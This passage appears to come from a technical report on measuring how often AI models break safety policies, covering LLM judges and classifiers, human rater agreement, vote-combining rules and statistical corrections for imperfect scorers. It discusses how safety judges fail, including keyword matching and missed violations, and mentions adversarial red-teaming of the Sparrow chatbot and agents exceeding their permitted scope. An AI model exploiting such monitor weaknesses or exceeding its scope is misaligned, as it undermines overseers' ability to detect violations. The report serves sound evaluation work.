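Here c is the cost. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe outputs above zero and those of safe outputs below it. A safe output with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss, but adding 5 to its cost would raise that to 3.05, so shifting every cost by the same amount now changes the loss.

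*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses an ordinary classifier instead of this model, to which it raises three objections. The most serious is that the model reacts to words such as "lock picking" in harmless text, though a classifier can learn to do the same. Another is that the model must give one of two harmless outputs a higher cost. This isn't necessarily a problem, since costs of −3 and −1 rank the outputs and leave both below zero. The third is that comparisons dominate training, because k outputs yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. However, the loss above has two label terms for every comparison.

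*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) sets the zero point of its score with an "outside option", which people can choose instead of any of the outputs on offer. An output's score is the log-odds of people choosing it over that option, so a negative score means that the output is probably not acceptable.

An anchor doesn't remove a reward model's other errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reward models can favour long answers and compress several qualities into one number, so a low score may mean that an answer is unhelpful rather than unsafe. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned scores also depend on which outputs people compared.

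### How to build a judge

A judge needs no new training data when the policy changes, because the policy is part of its prompt. Suppose a travel company wants to check its support assistant against two rules:

- R1: The assistant must not promise a refund. Explaining the refund policy is not a promise.
- R2: The assistant must not ask for a full card number.

In one reply, the assistant writes that it can't promise a refund but will look into it if the customer sends their full card number. This reply violates only R2, but a text search for "promise a refund" would also have flagged it as a violation of R1.

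The policy should state exactly what it forbids. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that tries and fails to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletion but not one against completing it. A rubric adds instructions for applying the policy. These might require the judge to assess only the assistant's conduct, so that a customer's abusive message doesn't count against the assistant, and to treat any instructions inside the conversation as evidence, not commands.

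The model might give a short explanation, followed by a last line with either the violated rules or the word NONE. Putting the explanation first allows the verdict to depend on it, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached the verdict. A parser, the code that extracts the verdict, then reads only the last line. If it searched the whole response for "R1", it could find a sentence explaining why R1 does not apply and record a violation, as the Greek scorer did with rejected options.

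Some judge responses contain no usable verdict, and evaluators treat these differently. Feng and colleagues count them as errors. On one test, 103 of 1,000 verdicts from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, were invalid. Its accuracy was 72.1% with those counted as errors and would have been 80.4% with them excluded. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a judge to check whether answers matched an expected unsafe answer. Of the 6,920 verdicts, 5% were empty, and the paper counted them as "false", so the true share of matches could be up to five percentage points higher than reported.

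Bugs in the code around a judge can also cause wrong verdicts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a bug had left a stray marker in front of one model's answers, which led the judge to mark correct answers as failures. After they fixed the bug, the measured change in fluency went from a loss to a gain.

A judge's verdict should depend on what the policy says, not how it is laid out. *LPG* (2026) tested this by reordering the rules. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, average accuracy barely changed (77.3% before and 77.7% after), but verdicts on individual cases were only 89% consistent. *LPG* also tested removing only the violated rule. If the judge is applying the policy it was given, its verdict should then change to "safe".

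For long policies, evaluators can ask a model about every rule at once or one rule at a time. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on conversations with policies that averaged 16 to 33 rules. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B found the exact set of violated rules in 13.6% of cases when it received the whole policy and 32.3% when it received one rule at a time. The stronger GPT-5.5 improved only from 34.9% to 37.1%. Part of the gain may come from how the one-rule prompts were prepared, because they already included the relevant context from the rest of the policy. Checking one rule at a time also requires many more calls to the model.

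Several judges can vote on each output. If three judges each err on 10% of outputs, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Real judges can disagree far more than such judges would. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) took the majority verdict of three open models on about 280,000 responses. All three agreed on about 22% of responses, and each pair agreed on 36% to 53%. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time, and any two would match 50% of the time. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, agreement as low as 36% suggests that some judges were consistently stricter than others. The majority verdict then largely reflects the judge of middle strictness, and adding a fourth judge could change it.

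### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

Yes-or-no verdicts can miss outputs that get worse without becoming violations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether grades would detect such changes. He fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked them about unrelated matters, such as whether they would accept more access than a task needs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sorted each reply into one of several categories, only one of which counted as acceptable. Kaplan calls this scorer a classifier, but it is a judge as this report uses the term. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned).

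The table compares models fine-tuned on harmful advice with the same models fine-tuned only on correct advice, for the questions about self-interest.

| Model | Harmful share of training answers | Change in acceptable replies | Change in mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 75% | −1.2 points | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 100% | −12.1 points | −0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 75% | −30.4 points | −1.74 |
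| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 100% | −42.9 points | −2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −30.6 points | −2.14 |

The two scorers largely agreed, and the grades added little. With reasoning on, 97% of replies from the Qwen model trained on correct advice already had the top grade, so the scale couldn't distinguish good replies from slightly better ones. The test setting mattered much more than the scorer. At 75% harmful advice, neither scorer showed a clear change with reasoning on, but both showed a large one in the same model with reasoning off.

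If a judge always grades one point higher than a person, their grades correlate perfectly, but they disagree about every output near the cut-off for a violation. *Chain of Risk* (2026) therefore reports both the correlation between judges' and people's grades and their agreement on which outputs are unsafe. On 80 examples, the correlation for 1-to-5 grades of final responses was 0.82. Cohen's kappa for the unsafe label derived from those grades was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

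Kaplan checked the yes-or-no judge on 60 replies. He labelled 20 himself, and an AI assistant labelled all 60. The judge agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time where a reply took a clear position. That is consistent with two disagreements in about 50 replies, which would give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 14% for the error rate. Kaplan's own labels are weaker evidence, because even if the judge had matched all 20, the upper bound on its error rate would be 14%. The 96% also excludes replies that misunderstood the question, which were the judge's known weakness. A separate check on harmful requests found agreement on 71 of 72 replies, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 7.5%.

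When Kaplan had the judge score 600 replies again, 98.5% received the same label, so repeated votes from this judge would change little. But a judge can make the same mistake every time. He argues that constant errors cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. That is true when nothing has changed, but missed violations can make a real change look smaller. On a separate task, the judge flagged only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful.

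### How accurate are current classifiers and judges?

Feng and colleagues tested several scorers on two sets of cases that come with their own policies. AdaptiveSafety, which they built, has 1,000 test cases, half of which are violations. Most of the cases are records of agents' actions. DynaBench has 543 cases, of which 267 are violations. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and sensitivity.

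| Scorer | AdaptiveSafety: accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | DynaBench: accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 93.8% | 41.6% | 83.1% | 74.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 65.4% | 21.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 19.6% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 82.2% | 3.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
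| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 26.2% | 8.4% | 51.9% | 2.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, flagged 42% of compliant cases on one test set and 9% on the other, so its false positive rate as a judge depends on the test set. AdaGuard and DynaGuard are small models trained to apply policies supplied in the prompt, and each outperforms the other on its own developers' test set. An evaluator with a new policy should therefore expect results closer to a model's score on the other developers' set, and possibly worse.

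*SafePyramid* sets a harder task, in which the judge must name every violated rule. GPT-5.5 named the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. These scores understate how useful a judge is for measuring a violation rate, because an evaluator who only needs to know whether any rule was broken doesn't need the exact set. Even a judge that is usually right about each rule can score low on exact sets. With independent errors, a judge with 96% accuracy per rule would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases, and one with 94% accuracy would get all 33 rules right in 13%.

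Zhang and colleagues found that judges often erred by matching keywords without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a claim the chatbot had quoted or rejected as one the chatbot endorsed. Judges also applied exceptions after finding one related phrase, even when the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Some of the counted errors may be correct verdicts, because the reference labels came from a majority vote of other language models, although experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

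A classifier can also have high average accuracy and still fail completely on part of a test. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast classifier for agents' actions, reports 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 records. On PrimeVul, a set of code with and without security flaws, the classifier scored 96.9% on single functions but 50.0% on pairs of functions. A classifier that called all code safe would get the same two results if about 3% of the single functions and half of the paired ones were flawed.

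Some papers check their judge against human labels on the outputs they are measuring. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 responses, half of which the judge had classified as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the responses, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.5% for the safety classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B. But 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were violations that it had classified as safe. That is 13% of the responses it had classified as safe, so the paper's violation rates are probably too low.

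## What do human raters contribute, and how far do they agree?

In the check of GPT-4o-mini, human labels revealed violations that the judge had missed. Such a check is only as reliable as its labels, and people often disagree about the same output.

Raters can do three jobs in a test. They can measure the violation rate directly by labelling a random sample of outputs. They can supply reference labels, which are verdicts that evaluators use to check a scorer and sometimes to correct its results. They can also settle what an ambiguous rule means, though this may require different people. Suppose the travel company forbids its assistant from promising a refund, and the assistant writes, "You should have your money back within a week." It is unclear whether this is a promise. A hundred members of the public could show how customers would understand the sentence, but only the company can decide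 whether to forbid it.

### A labelling protocol

A sound protocol has six steps:

1. Write the rule, including which part of the conversation to judge and whose harm counts.
2. Add examples of violations and compliant outputs, mostly borderline ones such as the sentence above.
3. Test the raters on outputs with known verdicts, and keep those who pass.
4. Have two raters label each output without seeing each other's verdict, the scorer's verdict or the name of the model.
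5. Have a third person who knows the rule well decide the disputed cases and add the reasons to the rule.
6. Keep the original verdicts, and report how often the raters agreed before anyone settled their disputes.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, broadly follows the last three steps. Two annotators worked independently, then resolved their differences by discussion. The paper reports their agreement before the discussion, after which it would necessarily have been 100%.

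Blind labelling matters because seeing an existing label can sway raters. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which presents safety training data in many languages, people saw each item's label and said whether it was correct. They endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, and both figures might have been lower if they had labelled the items from scratch. Some thought that fictional or softened scenarios still had harmful intent. According to the paper, such disagreements reflect both labelling errors and different readings of the rubric. Adding a sentence about fiction to the rubric would remove some of the differences in reading.

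### Raters who try to break the rules

DeepMind's tests of Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot that could search the web, are an early example of raters directly measuring how often a model breaks rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) divides good conduct into separate rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. In the adversarial test, each participant tried to make Sparrow break one rule and then judged whether it had. Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that participants succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which would put its rate near 24%.

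The 8% depends on how much effort went into the attack, as with any adversarial search. Another weakness is that the attacker also judged the results, and someone who has spent ten minutes trying to provoke a violation may be quick to see one. A second rater who didn't know the goal could have checked for this bias.

The researchers also dropped the cases in which the rater was unsure, which can change a rate this low considerably. Suppose raters review 100 conversations, find violations in 7 and are unsure about 10 others. The rate is 7.8% without the unsure cases and 17% if they all count as violations. The announcement gives neither the number of raters nor the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 8%.

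Asking about one rule at a time helped raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement as kappa does but works for any number of raters, was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general rule. *SafePyramid* later found a similar advantage for some language-model judges. Automated attackers, like those OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, now do much of the probing that Sparrow's participants did by hand.

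### Agreement when violations are rare

Two raters who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything, even if they have completely different ideas of what a violation is. Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged outputs at random, but at their actual rate. Suppose two raters each flag 1% of outputs and never flag the same ones, so they agree on 98% of outputs. Random flagging would give an agreement of 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. If each rater had flagged half of the outputs, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

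Kappa can be low when agreement is high, which many papers call a paradox. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, and reports a second measure, Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa. AC1 uses a different expected agreement from kappa's. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of outputs that the raters flag. The table applies both measures to two raters who each flag 100 of 10,000 outputs.

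| Outputs that both flag | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one rater's flags that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.980 | 0% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 0.49 | 0.990 | 50% |
| 80 | 99.6% | 0.80 | 0.996 | 80% |

AC1 is almost perfect for two raters who never agree on a violation. Kappa is close to the share of confirmed flags, which is what an evaluator of rare violations needs to know. The low kappa here therefore correctly reflects poor agreement on violations and isn't a paradox. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement measures, cites a similar caution from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than correcting the same estimate.

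Kappa becomes unstable when raters flag few outputs, which is a serious weakness. If two raters each flag 2 of 200 outputs, kappa is −0.01, 0.49 or 1, depending on whether they have none, one or both in common. In some subsets of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was exactly 0 because one annotator had given every item the same label. When that happens, the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, whatever labels the other annotator gives.

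*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a crisis, shows how far kappa and AC1 can diverge. Three clinicians had a kappa of only 0.21 on whether a reply moralised, where the split between yes and no was very uneven. On whether a reply de-escalated the situation, where the split was close to even, kappa was 0.61 and AC1 was 0.62. The paper treats AC1 as the more faithful measure for the uneven categories. That is reasonable for describing agreement over all replies, but a high AC1 doesn't show that the clinicians would agree on which replies belong to the rarer class. For another set of labels, on the safety of each turn in a conversation, kappa was about 0.03, and the paper left them out of its results. Adjudication would have done little to make those labels reliable, because the third person would have decided a large share of the cases alone.

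*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected measures. Publishing the underlying counts would be better still, because readers could then calculate any agreement measure. These are the numbers of outputs flagged by both raters, only the first, only the second, and neither. To get enough flags, evaluators can have two raters label more of the outputs that a scorer rates as risky, but a kappa from such a sample doesn't apply to the ordinary mix of outputs.

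### Combining several verdicts

When raters disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and the choice of rule can change the violation rate severalfold. Suppose 1% of outputs are violations that all three raters flag, another 5% are ambiguous, so that each rater independently flags each one with probability 0.2, and nobody flags the rest. The expected violation rate is about 3.4% if one flag is enough, 1.5% if a majority must flag the output, and 1.0% if all three must.

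| Rule | Ambiguous outputs that count as violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 49% | 3.4% |
| Average share of raters who flag it | 20% | 2.0% |
| A majority flags it | 10% | 1.5% |
| All three flag it | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The number of raters also affects the measured violation rate. With five raters, an ambiguous output would count as a violation 67% of the time under the "any rater" rule and 6% of the time under the majority rule. A company that moved from three raters to five could therefore report a lower or higher violation rate for the same model. Only the average share has the same expected value for any number of raters.

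The "any rater" rule is useful for finding outputs to review again when missing a violation would have serious consequences. But it can inflate the measured violation rate, because one careless rater can produce many false violations. A majority vote removes most careless errors, but it also overrules a minority that has noticed a real violation.

### Do verdicts depend on who the rater is?

Evaluators need many more than three verdicts per output to study disagreement. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They sought a balance of age and ethnic groups when recruiting, then removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

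A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of the questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. This applies the same "any" rule to a single rater's answers. With 16 questions, a rater who had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each one would call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

The crowd's majority verdict differed from an expert's in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% the reverse was true, so the violation rate was 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels. The majority rule may explain part of this, because a conversation counted as safe even if 40% of raters considered it unsafe. The experts also wrote the guidelines for raters and knew the policies better. But one expert gave each verdict and a pool of five then verified it, so the verification was not a second, blind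 label.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for this dataset. It lists 123 ratings per conversation, so this figure apparently includes the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed. It also found that raters' demographic groups predicted their ratings only weakly.

However, looking at one trait at a time can hide differences. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of gender or of most ethnic categories alone. But among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. These differences partly cancel out in an average over all women.

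Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for wider evidence. From 1,062 candidate records they found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about the raters. They fitted a statistical model in which each rating depends on how strict the rater is and how severe the item is:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remaining error

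They then added to the model the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, or their country's "cultural zone" (a group of countries where people express similar values in surveys). Each addition improved the model in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by only about 5% on average. Most of the variation in strictness was therefore between people with the same recorded background.

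A small average effect can still matter for particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, for about 10% of items, a pool without adequate cultural representation would probably choose the label "safe" even though raters from some cultural group would consider the item unsafe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of generated images, repeatedly compared five raters from one group with five from outside it. In a dataset of about 1,000 prompt-image pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 pairs as biased that the other raters marked safe.

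Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Saakyan and colleagues' 5% is not comparable with these percentages because it is a share of the variation between raters, not of all variation. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so people should disagree less about a typical sample. They also asked about prompts rather than outputs, and someone who finds a question about self-harm alarming may have no objection to a careful answer.

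### Error or information?

On one view, disagreement is mostly error that better instructions, training and adjudication should remove. Aroyo and colleagues' exclusion of 19 raters supports this view, as do the disputes about fiction. Vague questions can also create disagreement between groups. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters judged separately whether a generated image would harm them and whether it would harm others. Black raters' mean harm score was 0.39 higher than White raters' on the first question but only 0.19 higher on the second. If raters are asked only whether an image is harmful, some will answer the first question and others the second.

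On the other view, disagreement shows how different people experience an output, and a single label loses that information. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately speak of diversity instead of bias. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that members of a targeted group and outsiders differed significantly in how toxic they considered the same text. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw, and sometimes saw harm where members didn't. Careful training might not remove such differences, and if it did, the raters might only have learned to report the trainer's opinion.

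Which view is right depends on the specified preference. If the preference is a company policy, a rater who flags a permitted joke because they personally find it offensive has made an error. But if the preference is that few users should feel insulted, the evaluator is estimating the share of users who do, and needs raters who resemble those users. Policies that use words such as "demeaning" are harder, because even the people who wrote the policy may disagree about what it covers.

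Evaluators can identify some of the disagreement that comes from error. If a rater labels the same output twice, a few weeks apart, and gives different verdicts, the difference can't come from the rater's background. If raters agree more once a rule is made clearer, the old wording caused some of their disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully distinguish sincere differences in belief from mistakes and poor task design.

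Where raters still sincerely disagree, the evaluation should report how their judgments are distributed. Suppose all raters flag the same 2% of one model's outputs, while a fifth of raters flag 10% of another's and the rest flag none. On average, raters flag 2% of each model's outputs. The first model has a clear fault that engineers can fix, but the second has a behavior that most people don't mind and some strongly dislike, so someone has to decide whose view should prevail.

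### Time, strain and difficult outputs

Raters in the DICES study took a median of 120 seconds per conversation, though they had many questions to answer. At that pace, labelling 3,000 outputs twice takes 200 hours. Bounding a rate at one in a million requires three million outputs, and labelling each of them once would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Verdicts on agents can take far longer, because the rater has to follow a record of commands and files instead of a short chat.

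Tired raters make more mistakes, and reading threats or descriptions of abuse for hours can be distressing. The Sparrow study capped the amount of work to limit fatigue and surveyed the participants' well-being. These precautions are sensible, but they add to the cost.

Some outputs are also too technical for raters to judge. Because even experts find it difficult to verify an answer, Sparrow's participants judged only whether it was plausible and whether the cited evidence supported it. Sparrow's answers met both criteria on 78% of factual questions, but such answers can still be false. A rater who can't read code can't tell whether an agent's script deletes only temporary files, and agreement between two such raters wouldn't show that they were right.

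Language models can't fully replace human raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples. Saakyan and colleagues found that models did not reliably reproduce the verdicts of raters from different cultures. However, fine-tuned models could help identify the items on which those raters would disagree. Evaluators could then give those items to more people and spend less time on the rest.

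### When a model helps the raters

A model can also assist human raters, for example by pointing to the relevant passage in a long record, but raters may accept its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of assistance for people checking the accuracy of sentences, and compared them on cases where the model's confidence was low. The model alone was right on 60% of these cases and people without help were right on 69.3%, which is a good reason to leave such cases to people.

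Raters who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on cases the model got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting verdicts, each with its own argument, seemed to reduce this over-reliance on the model. It may therefore be safer to show raters the evidence first and the model's verdict only after they have recorded their own.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also observed anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. The study didn't test specialists, who may resist anchoring better, but a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that they may not always do so. Four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-generated critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.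 Four ratings are weak evidence, and the 2026 paper offers anchoring only as one possible explanation.

Anchoring would also undermine double labelling. Two raters who follow the same wrong suggestion agree with each other, so kappa would rise even as accuracy fell. Evaluators can check for anchoring by withholding the model's suggestions on a random share of outputs and comparing the verdicts. They can also plant wrong suggestions and count how many the raters reject.

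## How much does an imperfect scorer distort the rate, and can it be corrected?

With human labels, evaluators can estimate a scorer's sensitivity (Se) and its specificity (Sp), which is one minus the false positive rate. These two numbers determine how far the flagged share is from the violation rate. We treat the human labels as correct for now.

### From the violation rate to the flagged share

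Let r be the true violation rate and f the flagged share. The flags consist of the violations that the scorer catches and the compliant outputs that it flags by mistake:

f = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs are violations, and the scorer has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. On average, 10,000 outputs would divide as follows.

| | Violations | Compliant outputs | Total |
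|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| **Total** | **50** | **9,950** | **10,000** |

The scorer flags 2.44% of outputs, almost five times the true rate, and only 18% of the flags are real violations, even though it classifies 98% of outputs correctly. Compliant outputs outnumber violations 199 to 1, so a small error rate on compliant outputs produces more flags than the violations do.

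This scorer would produce a flagged share of 2% even for a model that never breaks the requirement. Real improvements therefore look much smaller than they are. If developers halved the violation rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, the flagged share would fall only from 2.44% to 2.22%.

The flagged share isn't always too high. It equals the true rate when false flags and missed violations cancel out, which happens at:

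r = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se))

For this scorer, the flagged share equals the true violation rate when that rate is 16.7%. Below that, the flagged share is too high, and above it, too low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a language model to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge had an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, so by the formula above, its errors cancel out at a rate of about 20%. For pairs of AI reviewers, whose raw rate was around 20%, correcting for the judge's errors changed the result by less than one percentage point. The correction mattered more for pairs that included a human, whose raw rates were around 5% to 8%. A raw rate of 5% would become 2.1%.

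### The Rogan-Gladen correction

To correct the flagged share, evaluators can solve the first formula for r. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the worked case, this gives (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, which is 0.5%. The denominator is called Youden's J (not the J that stands for the scorer in Chouldechova and colleagues' framework). It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags violations and compliant outputs at the same rate. The correction works only if J is above zero, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states for the same formula.

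The correction exactly recovers the true rate because we gave it the exact sensitivity and specificity. In practice, evaluators have to estimate both. In the table, the flagged share stays at 2.44% while the estimates vary.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.56% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.06% |
| 90% | 97.5% | −0.07% |

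A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the corrected rate, but a half-point error in specificity doubles it or makes it negative. Evaluators need about 3,000 human-labelled compliant outputs to estimate a specificity of 98% to within half a point with 95% confidence.

A margin of half a point is still far too imprecise here. Estimating the violation rate to within 0.1 points would take about 97,000 labelled compliant outputs. Labelling a random sample of the model's outputs, without using the scorer, would give the same precision with about 19,000 labels.

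Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but if the error had gone in the other direction, the corrected rates could have been just as inaccurate and still looked plausible.

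*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted scope, uses the correction more cautiously. Fixed checks identify some violations, and a judge that flags too much reviews the remaining runs. If m is the share of runs with a violation that the checks found, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags, then:

violation rate = m + (1 − m) × (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

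Suppose the fixed checks find violations in 4% of runs, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of the rest. The total violation rate is 13.6% before correcting for the judge's errors and 9.6% after. *ScopeBench* presents the rate from the fixed checks and the uncorrected total as its main results, and the corrected total only as a sensitivity analysis. This seems right when the judge's error rates come from a small pilot, because readers can see how much the result depends on them.

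A company that only needs to know whether a model meets a limit can convert the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this approach for testing failure rates:

limit on the flagged share = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × limit on the violation rate

To meet a 1% limit on the true violation rate, a model's flagged share under our scorer must be below 2.88%, so a model with a flagged share of 2.44% passes. If the scorer's specificity were 98.5%, the cutoff would be 2.39% and the same model would fail. A sound test therefore has to allow for uncertainty in the scorer's error rates as well as in the flagged share.

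### An interval for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these uncertainties in one interval. They count correct answers as positive, so their sensitivity is specificity in our terms, and the reverse. With violations as positive, their formula is:

variance of the corrected rate ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_c + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m_v ] / J²

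Here n is the number of outputs in the test set, which only the scorer has judged. The calibration set, which both people and the scorer have judged, contains m_c compliant outputs and m_v violations. The three terms in the brackets come from the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity. Because the formula divides by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval even if the terms in the brackets stay the same.

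With a test set of 100,000 outputs and a calibration set of 3,000 compliant outputs and 100 violations, the 95% interval in the worked case runs from 0% to about 1.1%. About 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so scoring another million test outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, and they adjust the flagged share in a similar way. This leaves some uncertainty even when the scorer made no mistakes on the calibration set. They cut off the interval at 0% and 100%.

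In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, the paper's 95% intervals, which account for the scorer's errors, contained the true violation rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored those errors almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. The lowest nonzero violation rate simulated was 5%, so the results provide little evidence about how well the paper's interval works for rare violations.

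Evaluators can make the interval narrower by choosing how many violations and compliant outputs to label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, estimate the error rates, and then divide the remaining labels using this rule:

m_v / m_c ≈ f / (1 − f) × √( (1 − Se) / (1 − Sp) )

In the worked case, the ratio is 0.056, or about one violation for every 18 compliant outputs. The rule is an approximation for accurate scorers that uses the flagged share in place of the true rate. Because most flags are false here, it calls for about five times as many violations as the exact optimum of one in 93. This makes the interval only about 2% wider, but violations are hard to find. Under the rule, a set of 3,100 labels would need 164 violations. At a rate of 0.5%, people would have to read about 33,000 random outputs to find that many.

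The labels might give a more precise rate without the scorer. Lee and colleagues compare their method with human-only evaluation, in which people label the same number of random test outputs and evaluators report the share that are violations. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85.4% for the corrected rate to have the lower variance at even one violation rate. At a violation rate of 0.5%, both would have to be about 99.5%. With our scorer, which has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the corrected rate has the lower variance when the violation rate is between about 3% and 88%.

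Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation. But GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. So a scorer's general reputation is not enough to tell whether using it with this correction will reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Prediction-powered inference

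Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, which becomes the calibration set, and evaluators adjust the human result using the scorer:

estimate = human mean + λ × (scorer mean on the test set − scorer mean on the calibration set)

The human mean is the share of calibration outputs that people call violations, and each scorer mean is the share of outputs that the scorer flags. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the scorer's verdicts affect the estimate. The original method uses λ = 1, and a later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimize the variance.

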